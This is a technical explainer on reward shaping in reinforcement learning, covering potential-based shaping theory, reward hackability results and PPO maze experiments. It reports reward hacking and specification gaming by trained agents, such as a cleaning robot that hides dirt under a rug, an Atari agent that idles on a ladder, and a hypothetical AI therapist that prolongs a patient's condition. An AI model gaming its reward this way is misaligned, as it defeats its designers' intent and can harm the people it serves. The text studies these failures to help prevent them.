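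**Milestones.** Suppose the state records whether the agent has passed the milestone, and there is no discounting. A bonus of m for passing it is then equivalent to shaping with a potential that rises from 0 to m at that point. For the bonus to cancel, the potential would have to return to zero when the run ends, which means subtracting m on the final step. Designers rarely do this, so every run that passes the milestone keeps m, and the agent may take a detour to get it. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose a direct route reaches the goal on the fifth step, while another passes the milestone on the fifth step and reaches the goal on the tenth. If the goal gives a reward of 1, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.66 and the detour 0.39 + 0.66m, so the detour is better when m exceeds about 0.41. If every successful route has to pass the milestone, as with a key to a locked door,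 this particular problem does not arise.

Subtracting the distance to the goal from the reward at every step uses a potential as if it were a reward. The agent then receives more reward for being close, whether or not it is getting closer. Since every step before the goal is penalized, it also has a reason to end the run. Suppose an agent starts five steps from the goal and, after each step, receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance, without discounting. Walking to the goal gives a total penalty of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Stepping into a pit one step in the other direction gives a penalty of 6 and ends the run, so the pit is the better choice unless the reward for reaching the goal is at least 4. Rewarding closeness instead of penalizing distance removes the incentive to enter the pit but gives the agent a reason to hover near the goal without finishing.

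*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the first of these problems in a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. When each step gave a negative reward and leaving the permitted region ended the run, there was a local optimum in which the pendulum left the region to avoid further negative rewards. A bonus for every step before the run ended removed that optimum. The paper warns that researchers have given too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with ending runs early.

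A potential difference depends only on the two states involved, so it gives the same value to every action that leads from one to the other. A penalty that varies between those actions therefore cannot be a potential difference. The designer may want such a penalty in the task reward, for example when a robot's energy use matters. When it is added only as a training aid, however, it can discourage the agent from exploring.

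*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests a very small penalty of this kind. The agent has to cross a grid on an invisible path, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within a run, so an agent with memory can find it by trial and error. The researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, which they say leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without the penalty, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of runs. With it, all five had a success rate of zero. They had settled on policies that avoided the penalty by not exploring.

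### Why a non-potential part can be useful

Despite these examples, every useful task reward contains a non-potential part, which defines the task. A reward without one gives every policy the same return from a given start, so the agent has no reason to prefer any behaviour.

In the two-state world, the task reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in B. The same calculation as before splits it into a gradient and a remainder that pays 0.75 for staying in B and charges between 0.22 and 0.28 for every other transition. Remainders add up, so the shaped reward's remainder is the task's remainder plus the bonus's:

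| Transition | Remainder of task reward | Remainder of bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.249 | −0.276 | −0.525 |
| Move from A to B | −0.224 | 0.251 | 0.028 |
| Stay in B | 0.749 | −0.224 | 0.525 |
| Move from B to A | −0.276 | 0.249 | −0.028 |

The sum still favours staying in B because the task reward outweighs the bonus for oscillating. If staying in B earned only 0.4 instead of 1, the sum would be about 0.15 on average for a move and 0.08 for staying in B, and oscillating would be the best policy. Whether the bonus changes the best policy depends on how its remainder compares with the task's, and whether the two favour the same behaviour. Doubling the task reward, for instance, adds a large non-potential term that cannot change the best policy, because it favours the same behaviour as the task.

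Some non-potential terms help in practice, but the benefit can depend on their size. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every step on which it had not fallen, then tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the agent had trouble discovering even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

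Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested two bonuses for reaching unfamiliar observations, neither of them potential-based. On the invisible path, one of them raised the success rate of their best network from 17% to 63%. It helped some other networks with memory much less, and the success rate of a network without memory fell from 6% to zero. These results don't show whether a bonus preserves the best policy, but they explain why designers continue to use terms without that guarantee.

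### How far a small term can move the best policy

A designer who keeps a non-potential term can at least limit the damage it does to the optimum. Let J(π) be the task return of a policy π, and suppose that adding the term changes it to

J′(π) = J(π) + k + δ(π)

Here k is a constant that is the same for every policy, and δ(π) is never larger than e in absolute value. Let π\* be the best policy under the task reward, and take any policy π that is worse than π\* by more than 2e. Then

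J′(π) ≤ J(π) + k + e < J(π\*) + k − e ≤ J′(π\*)

In the worst case, the term raises the return of π by e and lowers that of π\* by e, which narrows the gap between them by 2e. If the gap was larger than 2e, π still has a lower return than π\* and cannot be optimal under the shaped reward. Any policy that is optimal under the shaped reward therefore has a regret of at most 2e under the task reward.

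With the best choice of k, 2e is the difference between the most and the least that any policy can earn from the term. In the two-state world, an agent starting in A can earn between 0 and 5.26 from the bonus, so 2e is 5.26. The best policy has a task return of 9 and shuttling has a task return of 0. This difference is larger than 5.26, so the bonus cannot make shuttling optimal.

In larger problems nobody knows these extremes exactly, so a designer has to estimate them from the size of the per-step rewards. A reward between 0 and 1 per step can add up to between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The resulting bound of 10 is useless, since no policy is worse than the best by more than 9. Subtracting the potential-based part first gives a much better estimate. That part shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it belongs in k. The remainder is at most 0.276 in absolute value, so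 e is at most 2.76 and 2e is at most about 5.5, which is close to the true figure.

Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), a term that looks negligible at each step may not be negligible in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step can add up to 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal in many tasks. Malegaonkar and colleagues took this into account when they designed a deliberately useless bonus for the invisible-path task. The agent received about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a tile it already knew. With a discount factor of 0.995 and runs of at most 128 steps, no run could collect more than about 0.07, while the reward for success was at least 0.5. The bonus therefore could not make a policy optimal if its task return was more than 0.07 below the best. Even so, the five types of network with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of runs with the bonus, compared with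 14% to 20% without it.

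## Why invariance also preserves mistakes in the task reward

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot make a bad policy outrank a good one, but it also cannot fix a task reward that already ranks a bad policy first. In the Lego experiments, adding a potential-based term to the faulty grasping reward would have left the difference in return between flipping the brick and lifting it unchanged.

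In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent, a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The intended objective is to get the dirt into the bin, but the task reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises the count as much as vacuuming it. Covering is also quicker, because the robot doesn't have to empty its load before it deals with the next cell.

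Random exploration rarely found this reward, so Osei added a potential-based term. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, for a loaded robot, minus the length of a trip to the bin and then to the next dirt. After 500 training runs, the agent covered dirt and delivered none. It reached a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24 and scored 0 on the intended objective. (The paper's figures conflict on whether it dealt with two dirty cells or three.) The shaping term rewarded a loaded robot for approaching the bin, but a potential-based term later subtracts the reward it adds, so it created no net incentive to go there.

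Osei used a single layout and reports no agent trained without shaping, so the experiment doesn't show that shaping sped up the exploit. But there is a theoretical reason to expect that it can. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that learning is much faster with the ideal potential, which is the value of each state under the best policy. Those values are calculated from the task reward, including any mistakes in it. In the cleaning task, a potential calculated from the sensor reward would immediately penalize the robot for every step it spent going to the bin.

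### The only changes that keep the whole ranking

To ask how far a task reward can safely depart from the intended objective, it helps to imagine that the designer could write the objective down as a second reward function. The question is then when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer it for a fixed environment and discount factor. The order is the same exactly when three kinds of change, in any combination, turn one reward into the other:

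- adding a potential-based term
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average, as in the example of the fair coin.

The first transformation shifts all returns by the same constant and the last leaves them unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states. Multiplication widens or narrows the gaps between returns but keeps their order.

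To see why no other change belongs on the list, suppose two rewards rank all policies identically, so they share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose also that a third policy's return under the first reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best. An agent that follows the best policy in 30% of its runs and the worst in the rest has the same average return, so it ties with the third policy. The two must also tie under the second reward, so the third policy's return is 30% of the way from the worst to the best under that reward too. Returns under the second reward are therefore returns under the first, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

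Multiplying the first reward by that number and subtracting the result from the second leaves a reward that gives every policy the same return. In each state, this remaining reward must therefore make all actions equally good when averaged over next states. Only a difference in potential does this, apart from shifts of reward between next states that cancel out in the average.

A designer who cares only about preserving the optimal policies has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues describe every reward change that preserves them in a given environment. The designer can assign any new values to the states, provided that the optimal actions achieve those values and every other action falls short. The designer also chooses how far each one falls short, so the order of the remaining policies can change completely. In the two-state world, a bonus of 0.9 for moving from A to B kept the best policy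 but placed shuttling above staying in A, although the two had tied under the task reward.

The numerical size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to its effect. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which a reward is scaled by a tiny positive number and compared with its negative. The two rewards are almost equal on every transition, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

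### Hackable rewards

Requiring identical rankings may seem too strict, since a designer could accept a task reward that misses some distinctions as long as it never gets one backwards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this weaker requirement. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

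A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

Their example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. The numbers below are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| Intended value | Task reward | Hackable? | Reason |
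|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One more counted room always makes up for a dirty kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic earns more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen but are worth less |

The third row is also what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, which may make unequal options equal but must keep equal options equal and never reverse their order. All eight choices of rooms in that row have different intended values, and the task reward makes some of them equal without reversing any. The first row is not a simplification because the attic and the kitchen have the same intended value but different task rewards.

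These results assume that the robot never acts at random. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 and does work worth 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a randomly chosen half of days, earns 0.5 and does work worth 0.5. The second robot has a higher task reward but a lower intended value, so the pair is hackable if the robot can randomise.

In every environment, two rewards are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Mixing policies again shows why. Suppose the rewards share a best and a worst policy, and a third policy's return is 30% of the way from the worst to the best under the task reward but 60% of the way under the intended objective. An agent that follows the best policy in 45% of its runs and the worst in the rest has a higher return than the third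 policy under the task reward but a lower one under the intended objective.

Choosing a policy by lottery before each run may look like a trick, since a policy in the usual sense depends only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues handle ordinary policies with visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Its return is then a weighted sum:

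J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the stochastic policies fill a solid region. Each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless two rewards have the same direction within that region, a short step from any interior point can raise one return and lower the other.

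Because a small change in policy is enough, the result also holds within a small region of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for policies that are almost deterministic. A designer therefore cannot avoid it by assuming that training will produce only good policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using the slopes of the two returns. If the slopes point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy improves one return and lowers the other.

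A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite problem, leaves gaps between the points, so one can tilt a reward's direction slightly without changing the order of any two policies. Tilting it further, just until two policies tie, gives a different reward that still reverses nothing. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a finite set always allows such a reward if at least two of its policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition by adding that the points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only keep their order, reverse it or make them tie, and a tie would remove the only distinction the original reward makes.

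Algorithms such as PPO train stochastic policies, so the result for finite sets offers little protection during training. Potential-based shaping offers none, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The shaped reward and the intended objective are therefore hackable exactly when the task reward and the intended objective are.

### From a possible reversal to actual exploitation

A hackable pair of rewards can be harmless. In the two-state world, suppose the task reward is 1 for staying in B, and the intended objective adds 0.01 for staying in A. An agent that stays in A forever has a task return of 0 and an intended return of 0.1. A second agent always moves from A to B, and at each step in B it stays with a probability of 1% and otherwise goes back to A. Starting from A, its return is about 0.05 under both rewards, so the two rewards rank the agents in opposite orders. But moving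 to B and staying there is best under both, with a return of 9, so an agent that learns the optimum loses no intended return.

Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it treats both directions of disagreement between the task reward and the intended objective alike. If a robot earns reward for washing dishes, some policy may wash none and solve climate change, which is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable. Training for clean dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy. They are more worried about simple policies that do well on the intended objective but have a low task return. An agent may learn one of these early, which gives the designer confidence in the reward, and then abandon it as training continues.

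Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built imperfect rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem would count nearly any imperfect reward as hackable, so it could not have identified those five. Predicting exploitation would also require knowing which policies the learner is likely to reach and how much true reward is lost in each reversal, where the imperfect reward favors the worse of two policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than a chosen amount, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

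Another response is to ask for a guarantee that covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy under that reward and a reference policy. This rules out the case where the first beats the reference on the learned reward but does worse on the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies an agent passes through on the way to the best one.

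### Paying for a state because it is useful

Some errors in a reward come from correct knowledge of the task. A designer knows that a certain state leads to success and therefore rewards the agent for being there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward with value. They define it as using a reward R̂ that, after rescaling and shifting, is a blend of the true reward R and the optimal value function V:

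R̂ = (1 − β)R + βV

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. Policies are judged by average reward per step, so V measures how much more reward an agent can expect to collect from a given state than it would at the long-run average rate.

Their example is the earlier one, in which an agent leaves a resting state and passes through a gateway, where the reward is −1, to reach a prize. If the agent leaves the resting state with probability ε at each step and the prize gives a reward of M, the best average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 when ε is 0.01 and M is 100. If we set the value of the resting state to 0, the gateway has a value of about 97 and the prize state about 99, so the gateway is nearly as valuable as the prize despite its negative reward.

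Marklund and colleagues also calculate when an agent will stay in the gateway for good. It does so if the gateway's reward is higher than that of the resting state and also satisfies

R̂(gateway) > (R̂(rest) + εR̂(prize)) / (1 + ε)

With rewards of 0 for resting and 100 for the prize, the threshold is 0.99, so raising the gateway's reward from −1 to 1 is enough. In terms of the blend, the threshold is about 2% value, so a reward made of 97% true reward and 3% value crosses it. The agent then ends up with the worst possible policy, as it did when the gateway's reward was 5. By their theorem, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this outcome if the prize is large enough and ε is small enough.

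The environment is this sensitive because high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can frequently occupy some useful states whose true reward is well below average. If the agent rested for only one step between prizes, staying in the gateway would yield more reward only if the gateway's reward exceeded 50. If the agent could not stay in the gateway, it would collect the bonus once per cycle and still go on to the prize.

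The same confusion can arise when an algorithm learns a reward from human choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common learning method assumes that the choice reflects only the reward within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single step and people judge positions by their optimal value, the reward the method learns is the value function, up to a constant. With ε at 0.01, this complete conflation of reward and value makes staying in the gateway optimal for any prize above about 1.01, barely more than the penalty for passing through.

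They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed a ladder, which is a step towards a key, and stopped at the top. It could stay there indefinitely, while completing the level ended the game. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation that it stayed to keep collecting reward but doesn't establish that as the cause. Their other cases are hypothetical. For example, an AI therapist might earn reward whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder briefly resists a compulsion. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist would have an incentive to keep prompting short abstentions and never move on to longer ones.

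The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. The two conditions are still a useful warning sign. They suggest that a designer should check how often an agent can collect a bonus before considering how large it is.

### Paying only for the change in value

Potential-based shaping can use the same knowledge without creating the trap. The designer uses the gateway's value as its potential, so the agent receives a reward for entering the gateway and nothing extra for remaining there. The agent then loses that gain over the rest of the cycle. The table gives the average reward per step for the two policies, with ε at 0.01 and a prize of 100.

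| Reward used in training | Go on to the prize | Stay in the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Gateway reward raised from −1 to 5 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Task reward plus differences in potential | 0.97 | −1 |

With discounting, the agent even loses a little reward at every step it stays, as it did in B in the two-state world.

When the potential is the optimal value function, an action's average shaped reward is its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Marklund and colleagues mention work by Knox and co-authors on algorithms that learn the advantage and then use it as a reward. The exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, but agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated it. Errors in an estimated advantage need not cancel along a run, whereas errors in the potential do cancel under potential-based shaping, so a poor estimate of the potential may slow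 learning but cannot change the ranking of policies.

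## What agents do before they reach the optimum

Even a poor potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the invariance theorem doesn't limit how long an agent may take to find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, so the speed of learning often determines which policy the designer gets.

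The theorem is also about the returns of whole runs, while algorithms such as PPO learn from single steps and short stretches, often after dividing the rewards by a running measure of their size. An agent can therefore learn very differently under two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

### Shaping as a first guess

For one simple algorithm, the effect of a potential on learning is known exactly. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it corrects one entry:

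Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it to correct.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store Q-values in a table. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the task reward plus a shaping term with potential Φ. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that the same experience always changes both tables by the same amounts.

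The two-state world shows why, with potentials of 0 for A and 1 for B. The potentials enter the shaped learner's error through its reward and the unshaped learner's error through its estimates. When the agent first moves from A to B, the shaped learner receives 0.9 and estimates B at 0, so its error is 0.9. The unshaped learner receives nothing but already estimates B at 1, so its error is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the agent then stays in B, the shaped learner receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is again its error, and the unshaped learner's error is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9.

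The unshaped learner's estimates are therefore higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically. Under these conditions, a potential is a first guess at the value of each state, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose learner keeps its estimates in a table can use the guess to set their starting values and leave the reward unchanged.

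An agent's initial value estimates strongly affect how it explores. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the estimates start too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start too high, each action turns out worse than its estimate, which pushes the agent towards actions it has not tried. The time then grows only polynomially, provided that actions have predictable results.

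Even the ideal potential can fail with the wrong starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential in a grid of 25 by 25 cells, so that every correct action had a shaped reward of 0 and every mistake a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, an agent had to try every action, possibly several times, before the right one stood out. Starting at −1, a small mistake could look better than an untried action, and the agent kept repeating it. Estimates of 0 worked much better, and estimates slightly below 0 worked best. (The paper prints this last value as 0.01 but calls it pessimistic, which implies a minus sign.)

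Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store their estimates in a table and use fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it without qualification to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates.

### What policy-gradient methods learn from

PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it directly raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that potential-based shaping does not change the average update of a basic policy-gradient method. The shaping terms from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ), which does not depend on the action taken at that step, so on average they favour no action. However, they can make individual updates noisier, and the agent then needs more data.

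Gupta and colleagues also report that potential-based shaping often failed in their experiments, but their potentials depended on the action, which the theorem does not allow. One task was Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score up to 500. They gave a bonus for actions that matched a known policy, either directly or as a difference in "potential":

| Bonus for matching | Score with direct bonus | Score with difference in "potential" |
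|---|---|---|
| A good policy | 499 | 9 |
| A bad policy | 9 | 500 |

When the agent chooses correctly twice in a row, the discount makes the difference in potential slightly negative. The telescoping sum explains the whole reversal. From step t onwards, the terms add up to minus the potential of the action the agent has just taken, so the algorithm penalized the actions that the designer meant to reward.

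PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future return, and evaluates each action by whether it led to more return than the critic predicted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the shaping terms cancel out of this comparison once the critic has learned to predict V − Φ, where V is the value without shaping. Before then, they affect the policy directly, so they can do the most good or harm early in training.

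*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* describes a trading game in which shaping gave no reliable gain, and its tests suggest some possible reasons. On average, the shaped reward immediately penalized every departure from the calculated trading speed, but it also raised the spread of the single-step rewards by about 75%. In a separate test without shaping, which compared pairs of nearby actions in 120 states, the critics rated the better action higher only 51.7% of the time. A network of the same design could learn the right actions from examples, so limited capacity was not the main obstacle. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which cannot change the ranking of policies, lowered the payoff in all five training runs.

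Because algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards, many implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Dividing by a constant would be harmless, but this estimate changes, so the shaping rewards around a loop no longer cancel exactly. Suppose an agent in the two-state world receives 0.9 for entering B while the divisor is 1, then leaves B after the divisor has risen to 2. The penalty of 1 for leaving is halved to 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so the agent gains a net 0.45 from the loop. Real divisors usually change slowly, which makes the net gain much smaller.

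### Two mazes and 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects with PPO in two mazes from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the run without a reward. The layout changes with every run. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

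The experiments compared the straight-line potential described earlier with one based on the shortest path around obstacles, also scaled to −1 at the start. Both were calculated from the full map, so the reward carried information that the agent could not see. Each combination of reward, maze and view had 10 training runs of 3 million steps, for a total of 160 runs. The table shows the success rate averaged over training.

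| Maze and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons before training, so they could not choose the most favorable ones afterwards. In the lava maze, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives with either view. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference there, but it slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average in that setting, but its runs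 varied so much that the difference was not significant in the registered test (p = 0.22).

The unshaped agents' behaviour suggests why the shortest path helped. During the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their runs in the lava maze ended in death. After about 100,000 steps, most failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent had not crossed the line. The agents' main problem was finding the opening. The shortest path leads through it, while a straight line often leads into the lava.

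Another registered comparison tested the progress-only bonus, which does not penalize moving away from the goal. Agents trained with this bonus did not learn either maze in any of the 20 runs. The final agents looped in almost every test run, and in runs that timed out they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses. The corresponding shaping total was 2.05 to 2.50 with the potential-based version of the same distance signal.

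The researchers had also predicted that shaping would help more when the agent saw less. They measured how many steps the agent took from the line to the goal and found no evidence for the prediction, although the estimates were imprecise. Two effects may offset each other. When the view is small, a potential supplies more missing information, but the critic has to predict V − Φ from a patch that may not show where the agent is.

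### Why more agents died early in training

The death rates were exploratory, meaning that Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not register a test for them. The table gives the share of training runs in the lava maze that ended in death during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |

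The rule that the potential must be zero where a run ends predicts an increase, because all other potentials in these mazes are negative and stepping into lava therefore raises the potential to its maximum. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives the agent a shaping reward of about 0.5 for that step, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole run, the agent gains nothing by dying, because every run that ends in lava or at the goal has the same discounted shaping total of 1, and only the goal adds the task reward.

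Wiewiora's equivalence may help explain the early deaths, although his proof doesn't cover PPO. Shaping with these potentials resembles starting with value estimates between −1 and 0 for every living state and exactly 0 for death. Until the critic learns otherwise, dying has a higher estimated value than staying alive.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because both potentials are zero in lava and the straight-line one led to many more deaths. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it also rewards the agent for approaching the goal through the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered this potential by 0.118 in cells beside the lava. With the larger view, the death rate was 0.563, no better than before. The change penalizes moving next to the lava, but it also adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping into it.

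Agents with the progress-only bonus had the lowest death rate, 0.077 with the larger view. But they never learned the task, so a low death rate can simply mean that an agent is making no progress.

### How waiting can look better than succeeding

A potential-based term contains a small reward or cost that has nothing to do with progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar separate the two parts for any step that does not end the run:

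F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term measures progress, while the remaining per-step term depends only on where the agent is after the step. In the mazes, γ is 0.99 and the potentials are negative, so the per-step term is a small bonus. It is worth 0.01 per step at the starting distance, even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and it shrinks as the agent gets closer to the goal.

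The per-step term can make waiting more profitable than it would be without the term if rewards are added up without discounting, but not if they are discounted, apart from the small remainder at the time limit. The table compares the total reward, including the task reward, for an agent that waits at the starting distance until the limit of 324 steps and one that reaches the goal in 20 steps.

| Behaviour | Undiscounted total | Discounted total |
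|---|---|---|
| Waits until the time limit | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Reaches the goal in 20 steps | 2.0 | 1.8 |

This seemed to explain another exploratory result. In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Their agents looped until time ran out, collecting undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 when they reached the goal. With the larger view, all 10 runs learned.

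To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the per-step bonus into a small cost. Two of the 10 new runs still never learned, while every run without shaping learned. In the eight runs that succeeded, timeouts now had a lower shaping total than successes, as intended, but looping was about as common as before (47% of test runs, up from 41%). The per-step term alone therefore doesn't account for the failure. The researchers suspect the critic's narrow view or the normalisation of rewards, but tested neither.

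The shifted runs were designed after the failures were seen, and 10 runs are too few to detect a modest improvement. The whole study used two small mazes and one PPO configuration, which was not tuned for each reward. It also did not separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of extra information. One way to do so would have been to give the critic the distance to the goal directly.

### Choosing a constant for the potential

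Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential changes the reward at each step without changing how the potential ranks those states. Müller and Kudenko show how to choose the constant for Q-learning. Suppose all estimates start at Q₀. The first time an agent tries an action, its estimate rises if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

The designer wants a step's estimated value to rise if the step raises the potential, and not otherwise. If the task gives −1 per step and the initial estimates Q₀ are 0, a modest rise in potential does not offset the −1, so even good steps lower their estimates. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from every non-terminal potential adds b to the reward for every step except the last, so setting b = 1 cancels the −1 on those steps.

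In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only when b, the constant added to every potential, matched their starting estimates. When the task instead gave −1 per step, the right shift was to lower the potentials by 20, given a discount factor of 0.95. Some runs with this shift succeeded very quickly, while others did not succeed at all. Müller and Kudenko treat the state where a run times out as terminal, so being cut off there brought a large positive reward. The agents' table of estimates linked that reward to the state but not to the time limit, and some agents kept going back.

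The sign of the shift b also mattered for a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and every step gives a reward of -1. Agents solved this task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and did better with 1. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of 1, shaping sped up learning when b was zero or negative, but agents with a positive b scored close to zero.

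No constant works for every step when the potential varies continuously. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential of 10, an improvement of less than about 0.1 earns a negative shaping reward, because discounting lowers the new potential by more than the improvement raises it. This is a particular concern in robotics, where little changes from one step to the next.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run, using 100 control steps per second. They found that discounting in the shaping term could make learning unstable, so they set the discount to 1 there and kept 0.99 for PPO. This removes the per-step term but gives up exact policy invariance, because it leaves a small extra reward for states with a high potential. Their three potentials add up to at most 6, so the extra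 reward is at most 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 per step, while following the speed commands earns up to 15.

Earlier studies, mostly in grid worlds and other small problems, had found that potentials greatly sped up learning. Jeon and colleagues found that potentials sped up learning only marginally for the humanoid, and that their main advantage was easier tuning. They rewarded an upright torso, a target height and a regular leg posture, either directly at every step or through potentials. Varying the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values affected the potential-based version much less. With large direct rewards, agents held the rewarded posture even though it made them run worse.

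### Potentials taken from the agent's own estimates

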